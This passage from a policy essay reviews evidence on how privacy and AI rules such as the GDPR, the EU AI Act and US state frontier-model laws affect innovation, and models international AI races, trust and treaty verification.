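Janßen and colleagues also had no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42 per cent of apps by EU developers disappeared, as did between 38 and 50 per cent of those from six other countries, including Japan and India. The researchers attribute this similarity to the law's worldwide reach, but it would also be expected if Google was deleting old apps everywhere.

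The fall in launches is harder to dismiss, because it happened in Apple's store too. But it began in 2017, before enforcement, so developers may have been preparing for the law, or the market may already have been full. If the GDPR caused only a quarter of the fall, users' loss would be roughly 8 per cent by the same formula. More direct evidence comes from Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

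Users gained some privacy in return. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive information, such as location or contacts, fell from about 50 to 44 per cent, though part of the fall continued an earlier trend. None of these figures measures the value of that gain, so they can't show whether the law was worthwhile. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this is a general problem with privacy rules. Their costs appear in company accounts and give companies a reason to lobby, but their benefits don't appear there.

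### Fewer deals, or deals somewhere else?

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found that monthly venture capital deals, in which investors buy shares in young companies, fell by 26.1 per cent in the EU relative to the United States after the law took effect. Their data ran from January 2014 to April 2019. The drop was about 30 per cent for companies up to three years old and 31 per cent for those that relied most on data, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

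These declines are relative to a comparison group. Total European venture investment kept growing until 2021, as Martin and von Grafenstein (2026) note in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review of this research.

Such comparisons can also exaggerate the loss of innovation when investment moves. Suppose the EU and the United States each have 100 deals a month. If a law prevents ten European deals, the EU falls by 10 per cent relative to the United States. If those ten deals move to the United States instead, the EU has 90 and the United States has 110, a relative fall of 18 per cent, even though the total number of deals is unchanged.

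Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, report a similarly large fall when they compare the EU with countries such as Israel, Japan and Canada, so a shift of deals to the United States probably doesn't fully explain it. Even so, they see something like a prisoner's dilemma between countries, in which each can attract investment with lax rules even if all would be better off with strict ones.

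In a later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21 per cent relative to deals in American companies. Deals by EU investors fell by 13 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to join deals led by Europeans, which offset part of the decline. Two of the four economists disclose support from an organisation called Data Catalyst.

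### Drug trials and AI patents

Medical research shows signs of all four effects. Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao studied drug companies that had done a lot of research in Europe before the GDPR. According to UCLA Anderson Review, these companies ran about 18 per cent fewer Phase II trials, which test whether a drug works, after the law took effect. Trials under the law took longer and covered fewer diseases, and companies used fewer European sites.

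*Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (2025) estimates a much larger effect on drug and biotechnology companies, a 39 per cent cut in research spending four years after privacy laws took effect. This is so far above most other measured effects that it needs confirmation. Laws other than the GDPR may also hold back research. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a Finnish study in which research on medical registries suffered under a national law on reusing health data but not under the GDPR.

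The GDPR seems to have changed the direction of AI research more than the amount. In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) classified AI patents from 57 countries by how much data the methods needed. Companies more exposed to European markets moved towards methods that need less data. The shift was small. Martin and von Grafenstein report that data-saving patents rose by 1.6 per cent and data-intensive ones fell by 1.5 per cent, while total AI patenting by EU companies fell by 1.1 per cent.

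German companies also changed the kind of innovation they produced. Up to 2020, their total output of innovations did not fall, but sales of products that were new to the market fell by 0.9 per cent, and sales of products that were new only to the company rose by 1.8 per cent. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many companies were reworking existing products to comply with the law, without making them more useful to customers.

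Smaller and younger companies did worse in most of these studies, partly because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A programme that costs €200,000 a year takes 10 per cent of revenue at a company that earns €2 million, but 0.02 per cent at one that earns €1 billion. Research cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* found that the GDPR cut technology companies' profits by about 2 per cent, with a heavier burden on small ones, and that websites switched to the largest suppliers of web technology.

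A short AI race is usually safer with fewer developers, so a rule that drives out small companies might make it safer by accident. But if those companies could never have won, their departure would not affect safety.

### Can rules make companies more inventive?

In 1995, the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can push companies to find better methods, which offset some or all of the cost of complying. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) summarises the tests of this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis. The weak version, that rules prompt innovation, has some support. For example, carbon prices have shifted patenting from combustion engines to cleaner technology. The strong version, that companies end up more competitive overall, remains contested.

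The GDPR also gives the weak version some support. It created a market for software that tracks personal data and records consent, although American companies came to dominate it. A study of 11 large American financial companies found that those with more European business later invested more in AI and got more out of it. One explanation is that the law forced them to organize their data. But the sample was small, and all the companies in it were rich enough to afford the work.

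Greater trust might also help innovation by making people more willing to try new products, but the one empirical study Martin and von Grafenstein found of the GDPR's effect on trust had a negative result. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that common standards can make it easier for new companies to enter a market, and that the trade-off between safety and innovation is largely illusory. The standards have to be clear, however. In surveys by Bitkom, a German digital-industry association, about 80 per cent of companies still called legal uncertainty a key challenge six years after the GDPR took effect.

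Tomić and Dragičević make a stronger claim for European regulation. They counted patent applications in the relevant technologies before and after the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the proposal for the EU's AI Act. The number of applications did not fall in any of the three cases. Green and AI patents grew faster in the EU than in the United States. Privacy patents grew more slowly, by 23 per cent compared with 47, but the EU led among patents with international applicants or inventors, which they treat as higher in quality. They also attribute only about 2 per cent of the gap between European and American research spending to regulation, and much more to capital markets, the mix of industries and public funding.

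These results don't show that the rules were harmless. For the GDPR, Tomić and Dragičević counted patents in computer security and cryptography, where a privacy law creates demand. Any damage would more likely appear in products that use personal data. The Green Deal came with a plan for €1 trillion of investment, so the money may have helped more than the rules. The 2 per cent figure uses an index of product market regulation, which mainly measures barriers to competition, so it is weak evidence about data or AI rules.

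The weak version of the Porter hypothesis may be enough to matter for AI safety. If every developer has to test its models, somebody can make money by inventing faster tests, and skipping tests then saves less time. As an earlier section showed, this eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it.

### The thin evidence on AI rules

Hardly anyone has measured the effects of AI rules themselves. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, and makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks. Its rules take effect in stages, and the timetable has changed since the Act was adopted, so much of the research examines reactions to the proposal or forecasts its cost.

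The favourable result for AI patents, for example, compares 2016–20 with 2021 alone, the year in which the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Results from later data are mixed. AI start-up formation may have fallen in the EU relative to the United States, but patents and funding for medical AI seem to show no lasting change. Even a clear relative fall would be hard to attribute to the Act, because ChatGPT appeared in the same period and set off an investment boom centred on American companies.

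Forecasts of compliance costs depend heavily on their assumptions. In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, predicted that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels institute that had worked on the Commission's own cost study, disputed the estimate, partly because the most expensive requirements apply only to high-risk systems.

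Surveys have a similar problem. In 2024, 52 per cent of companies told the industry association Bitkom that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI. In a survey by the research institute ZEW, only 24 per cent of German companies in the information economy said that the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI. The surveys used different samples and questions, but Bitkom also has an interest in reporting a high figure.

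Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or weakened features to comply with requirements, while 60 per cent had not. The survey dates from October 2025, before the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems applied, so many of these changes were probably responses to other laws. Regulators may also have been right to discourage some of the removed features.

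Evidence that AI rules drive companies out of Europe is weak too. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), from a network of free-market think tanks, reports that 40 of 147 "unicorns" (start-ups worth at least $1 billion) founded in the EU have moved abroad, mostly to the United States. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness gives the same count for companies founded between 2008 and 2021, before the AI Act became law. Many could have moved to be closer to investors or customers. The think tank Bruegel points out that Europe was already far behind in high-tech research in 2003, with 22 per cent of world spending to the United States' 55 per cent.

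Tomić and Dragičević argue that Europe is not losing AI talent either, because European companies file more AI patents on inventions made in the United States than American companies file on inventions made in Europe. But patents record where inventors live, so a French researcher who has moved to California counts as American. The method therefore misses the kind of emigration that worries European governments.

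Delayed releases are the easiest effect to observe. Apple's AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and EU iPhones about five months later. Apple had blamed the delay on the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Apple could keep developing the features in the meantime, so a rule like this can make the public wait for AI products without slowing the race to develop them.

### Laws aimed at the largest developers

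Three American states have tried to spare small companies. California's SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

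| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53**, California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| **RAISE Act**, New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| **SB 315**, Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

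SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short for studies like those of the GDPR. The burden is probably light for the companies it covers. A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold, and less than 0.01 per cent for Anthropic at its September 2026 rate of about $65 billion a year. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models pay nothing directly.

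A threshold suits a short race if it covers every developer that could win and few others. In the model of Han and colleagues, one unsafe developer outside the rule is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. Revenue is an imperfect guide to which developers could win. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while planning to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring frontier developers below the revenue threshold to publish basic information about new models and report critical incidents.

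The computing threshold has the opposite weakness. Better methods can produce the same capabilities with fewer operations, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below it. Cheaper computing also lets more ordinary companies cross it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and has no revenue test. The Act is therefore less likely than California's law to miss a contender, but more likely to burden other companies. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, which should help if lawmakers act on them.

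The duties fit the dilemma less well than the thresholds do. None of the three laws limits the speed of development. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes, whereas the penalty needed in the earlier calculation for a short race was about 13 per cent of the prize. Published frameworks and incident reports could still help developers that would hold back if they trusted their rivals, as in a stag hunt. Audits would provide better evidence for that trust, but Illinois will not require them until 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers a year before that.

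## When governments also fear losing the race

A government that limits AI development has to consider what other governments will do. If its rules are stricter than theirs, companies may move abroad or a rival country may get ahead. Jia, Jin and Wagman saw something like a prisoner's dilemma between countries in privacy law. The same problem can arise in AI safety, where much of the possible harm crosses borders.

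Suppose ten countries can each adopt a safety rule that costs their companies 3 and prevents harm worth 10, spread evenly over all ten countries. A country that adopts the rule gets back only 1 of the 10, so it ends up 2 worse off, whatever the others do. If all ten adopt the rule, each gains 10 and pays 3. This is the public goods game from the first section, with governments in place of developers. The dilemma is weaker for large countries, since one that would suffer 40 per cent of the harm has reason to adopt the rule alone. It is stronger if companies move abroad in response, because the country then loses the company and the harm happens anyway.

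Competition between governments also helps by discouraging over-regulation. If the rule costs 3 and prevents harm worth only 2, a country that adopts it loses more than it gains, falls behind, and has a reason to repeal it. If the rule prevents harm worth 10, all of which would occur at home, the government should keep it even if no other country has one. Competition therefore weakens rules most when they address harm that crosses borders, such as harm from an AI system that escapes human control.

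Some rules are also easier to escape than others. Companies can't avoid the EU's AI Act by moving abroad, because it covers any company that sells in the EU. But a limit on the speed of development binds only developers in the country that sets it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few of them could have afforded the computing power that the most capable models now need, so an agreement on those models might require only a handful of governments.

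### "If we regulate, China wins"

For the United States, the main rival is China. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the AI race in 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to adopt "European-style regulations". This argument holds only if rules slow the country that adopts them, China does not slow down too, a lead in AI is decisive, and losing would do more harm than racing. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it does not deliver the security it promises.

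Safety work takes time, so a rule that requires it may well slow companies down. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, an American law that raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. But clear procedures can save time. Britain's financial regulator cut the average authorisation wait for companies in its regulatory sandbox by 40 per cent. The median review time for a new drug in America fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992.

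These examples show that a good review is faster than a bad one, but not that it is faster than no review, which is the relevant comparison if a rival has none. The delay also depends on the rule. A large AI company loses little time by publishing a safety framework, whereas a speed limit is designed to slow it down.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in January 2025 that China would "obviously not" accept the kind of rules that President Biden had imposed. Abiri replies that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Companies need a security assessment before they offer a product to the public, which delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. However, the Chinese government dropped a general licensing requirement from the final version of the rules, and a company can keep developing a model while it waits for permission to sell it. The rules show that China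 is willing to regulate AI, but not that it would slow the race.

Chinese developers might slow down somewhat even without an agreement if they depend on copying American companies. Abiri cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. If American companies slowed down, their followers would have less to copy, although they could still close the gap.

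### How much is a lead worth?

Those who favour speed expect early leads to last because the leader can afford larger data centres, the United States can restrict exports of advanced chips, and customers may not want to switch once they have built products on one company's models. Abiri argues that AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last. On a website where users compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. At the end of 2026, the best openly available models were Chinese and were some months behind the leading American ones. American companies also had stronger models they had not released.

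In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri concedes that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive benefits. The strongest reply to the paper starts from that concession. If AI soon does most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking, because the leader's systems would improve faster than the follower's. And if China is only months behind, a one-year American pause could let it take the lead. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

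However, if AI improves itself fast enough to make a few months decisive, racing is most dangerous just when winning is most valuable, because developers have little time to find out whether they can control the AI. Abiri adds that haste can make a country less secure well before AI reaches that point, since lightly regulated models can help its enemies with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Whether to race then depends on how losing compares with a catastrophe. The following figures are only an illustration.

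| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of winning if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulate** | 10% | 50% |
| **Race** | 20% | 70% |

Let L be the harm from losing and D the harm from a catastrophe. The expected harm from regulating is 0.1D + 0.9 × 0.5L, or 0.1D + 0.45L. The expected harm from racing is 0.2D + 0.8 × 0.3L, or 0.2D + 0.24L. Racing is better only if losing is at least 48 per cent as bad as a catastrophe. If the rules delay the country so little that it still has a 65 per cent chance of winning, losing would have to be a third worse than a catastrophe. A person who thinks Chinese dominance would be almost as bad as human extinction should race in the first case but not in the second. Someone who thinks extinction would be ten times worse should not race in either.

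### A capable rival that is falling behind

Models of races between states suggest that whether a bigger lead is better for the leader depends on how far behind the rival is, though the argument about China assumes that it is better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. Each can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a weaker but safer one. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, it can deploy it without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, the enmity between the states, which is always less than 1. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the model as a combination of a nuclear arms race and a patent race.

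A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows what drives the results. Suppose the laggard is certain to lose the race if it waits, but has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it deploys now. Its expected loss is *e* if it waits and 0.1 + 0.6*e* if it deploys, so it is better off deploying if *e* is above 0.25. If its chance of winning were only 5 per cent, the expected loss from deploying would be 0.1 + 0.85*e*, and *e* would have to be above 0.67.

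A state that is hopelessly behind has little reason to cut corners. One that has caught up can often be careful, because it can achieve the same performance with an AI system it understands better. The most dangerous rival is a hostile one that still has a good chance of winning, but only if it takes risks. If the trailing state catches up, the risk of disaster falls when hostility is high and that state is capable, but rises when hostility is moderate or the state is weak.

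If China is trailing but capable and hostile, export controls that keep it a few months behind could make the race more dangerous than either a tie or a much larger American lead would. Stafford and colleagues caution against trying to control the size of the gap. They suggest reducing enmity may work better, and in their model less enmity never increases the risk. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, but that evidence is weak.

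Making the technology safer can also backfire. In one of the model's examples, with low enmity, neither state deploys the most capable version it can build if doing so carries a 21 per cent risk of disaster. If safety research cuts that risk to 16 per cent, both states deploy it immediately, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. A large enough improvement still helps, because once both states are deploying the most capable version immediately, they can't become any more reckless.

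### What rivals know about each other

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. As before, a state's score is its capability minus its safety level. The leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, both states are equally likely to win, and when *m* is very high, even a tiny lead is enough to win.

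The next table applies their formula for states that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. It assumes that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a lead of 0.2 wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% |
| 3 | 65% | 12% |
| 6 | 77% | 35% |
| No luck involved | 100% | 50% |

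The last row matches the original result for two teams. When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to improve a state's chances of winning, so both states are more careful. This gives some hope for races in which nobody knows what the next breakthrough will require. Decisiveness probably rises as researchers become more certain what work remains. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important findings on nuclear fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast roughly how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily to build one first.

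Decisiveness also affects whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but may both drop their precautions if they learn that they are close. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead is enough to win.

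Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply their model to history, with mixed success. They attribute the American build-up of long-range missiles to the belief that the country was behind. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of these missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. But by 1961, the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Most of the build-up came after that, and the country had more than 1,000 by 1965.

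In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's systems are dangerous too, each state gets less benefit from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. When both states' precautions matter equally, the chance of disaster in the table's third row rises from 35 to 68 per cent. This version seems to fit AI better, because a system can do harm during development even if its developer never wins the race.

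### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The EU postponed part of its AI Act. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in products already covered by other safety laws were delayed by a year, to August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The organisations writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. Under the original dates, companies would have had to follow the rules before anyone had agreed on how to show compliance.

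Raposo (2026) says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the language around the change also emphasised Europe's competitiveness. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In Raposo's view, the EU gained time without deciding which requirements were excessive.

The delay is weak evidence of a race to the bottom on the most capable AI. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the amendment added new prohibitions that took effect in December 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake it for a broad pause in regulation.

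In the United States, the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, the House passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Supporters of the moratorium warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. Google had asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and OpenAI had warned that a "patchwork" of rules could undermine American leadership. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California, New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs.

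A federal safety standard could end the dilemma between states, because no state could then attract companies by offering weaker rules. Overriding state laws without setting a federal standard would instead leave every state without rules.

Trump's statements became somewhat more favourable to precautions during the autumn of 2026. In September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). When company leaders called for a slowdown, he answered "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Open Magazine, *AI’s Brake War*, 2026). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg,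 *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). This position is compatible with audits and other precautions that barely slow AI development, but much less so with a limit on the pace of development, at least while China has no such limit.

China's response left unclear whether it would accept a slowdown. TechRadar reports that Beijing dismissed the slowdown calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. Open Magazine describes China as promoting cooperation while refusing to treat governance as a contest that others must stop China from winning. Amodei had combined the call for pacing with a warning about a Chinese lead, so Chinese officials could reasonably see the proposal as a plan to keep China in second place.

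On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Earlier international efforts produced much weaker commitments. Abiri points out that the only binding promise in the Bletchley Declaration, which countries adopted at the first AI safety summit in 2023, was to meet again.

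### What a rule across borders would need

States face the same problems of trust and detection as companies, but no government above them can enforce an agreement. Kaplow, who studies the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, argues that each member complies only as long as the others do. Members are often unsure whether the others are complying, and a good track record reduces that doubt.

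Building such a record takes time. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is secretly cheating, and inspections would catch a cheat 30 per cent of the time each year. In the first section's stag hunt, restraint was worthwhile only if a country was at least 75 per cent confident in the other side. Reaching that level would take four years of inspections that found no violation, or one year if inspections caught a cheat 80 per cent of the time. In a short race, countries therefore need strong inspections, because there is not time to build a long record.

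Inspectors could count advanced chips and find large data centres, but they would have more trouble finding out what the chips were doing. Under the common rule in Gan's model, labs cut research from half of their computing power to almost nothing while continuing to serve customers. From outside, their data centres could look as busy as before. Inspectors would need to see records of what the labs were running, and states may regard those records as military secrets.

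Punishment also has to come before the cheating country wins. Each country can put some pressure on the other, since the United States and its allies control the supply of the most advanced chips, and China processes most of the world's rare earth metals. But trade restrictions work slowly, and a cheating country can keep using the chips it already has. The other country can respond faster by resuming its own development, but that threat deters cheating only if that country could still catch up.

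Finally, the country that is behind needs a reason to join, because an agreement that only froze both sides would keep it in second place. The United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the 1946 Baruch Plan, but would have kept its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that states later agreed on test bans and on limits to the spread of nuclear weapons.

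The later agreements offered something in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the agency that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, models a similar bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, because the leader can stop sharing if the laggard cheats, and the laggard can resume the race if the leader stops sharing. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind may prefer to try to win, while one far behind poses too little threat for the leader to share with it.

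The United States could offer China chips, medical discoveries or access to its models. AI, however, is harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts than nuclear technology. A country has to process reactor fuel further to make a bomb, but it could use the same chips and models to design drugs or to build more capable AI. After a violation, the United States could withdraw access to a model in an American data centre more easily than it could recover chips from China. For the same reason, China might not value that access much.
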